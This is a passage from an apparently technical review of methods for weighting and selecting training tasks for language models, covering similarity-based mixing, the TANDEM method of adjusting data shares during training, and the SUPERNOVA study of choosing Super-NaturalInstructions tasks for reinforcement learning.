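The first term favors tasks that resemble many others, since they represent the collection well. The second penalizes giving large shares to tasks that resemble each other, since they are partly redundant. The ratio $a/b$ sets the balance between the two. With $n$ tasks and $a/b = 1/n$, the formula gives every task an equal share whatever the similarities are, so the result depends heavily on $a/b$, which someone has to choose.

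Chanda and colleagues report that their mix gives better results than equal shares or shares proportional to dataset size, on models of about 7 billion parameters. They aim for a good general mix rather than the best one for a particular unseen task. Because $S_{ij}$ always equals $S_{ji}$, their method could not represent the relation between definitions and multi-hop questions either.

### Optimizing the shares during training

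*TANDEM* (2026) adjusts each source's share of the mix during training instead of calculating it from similarities. It trains two copies of a model, one on the training data alone and the other on the training data plus validation data, which is extra data from the same sources. It periodically compares the copies, increases the share of the sources on which the extra data helped most, and resets the second copy to match the first.

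The paper also explains when such adjustments are worthwhile. If the goal is a low total loss over all sources, and each source has the same loss on training and validation data, then training on equal shares already minimizes that total. This is roughly true of pretraining, where data is plentiful and a model sees each text once. In instruction tuning, models often see the same examples several times and begin to memorize them, so training and validation losses diverge and unequal shares can help.

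Choosing shares by validation loss works only as well as the validation data represents what users want. If nearly all the validation answers are labels and short phrases, the method is unlikely to increase the share of stories. *TANDEM* also needs data from every source it is meant to improve, while Siboni and Rostami predict accuracy on a task type with no training examples.

### Selecting academic tasks for reinforcement learning

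In *SUPERNOVA*, Suvarna, Phan and colleagues (2026) put Super-NaturalInstructions to a new use, as a source of problems for reinforcement learning. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-0.6B on each of 83 tasks from the collection, with the same amount of computing for each. They then tested every copy on 23 difficult reasoning tasks and measured the share of problems it solved in at least one of eight attempts.

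Accuracy ranged from 13.9% to 21.5%, depending only on the training task, and training on several of the tasks made the model worse than it was before. Similarity between the training and test questions was a poor predictor of which tasks would help, as Siboni and Rostami also found. The difficulty of the training task was no better as a predictor.

The most useful task came from Perspectrum, a dataset that Super-NaturalInstructions lists under textual entailment, like RTE. Supervised training on RTE had made mT5 answer "True" or "False" to almost everything. In reinforcement learning, a program checks only the final answer, and the model can write out its reasoning first. The model therefore doesn't learn from the stored label to stop after one word, which may be why a classification task can be useful here. The two experiments also use different models and measures of success, so the training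 method may not be the only reason.

Suvarna and colleagues then combined the best tasks. When they ranked tasks by average score, a model trained on the top two solved 21.7% of the test problems, compared with 17.4% for the top four and 18.3% for the top 16. Some decline is to be expected, because each added task had scored lower than those already in the mix. The early experiments chose tasks at random, so an added task was as likely to be good as any other.

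Choosing the best two tasks for each of the 23 test tasks worked slightly better, at 22.8%. The resulting collection has 31 tasks, so including many tasks did no harm when each was chosen for a test task. On four benchmarks not used in the selection, training on this collection raised the average score from 53.5% to 64.6%. Most of the gain came from BIG-Bench Hard, and the score on mathematics problems fell slightly.

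The method needs answers that a program can check, so Suvarna and colleagues rewrote the original instructions as questions with such answers. Essays and stories do not meet this requirement.
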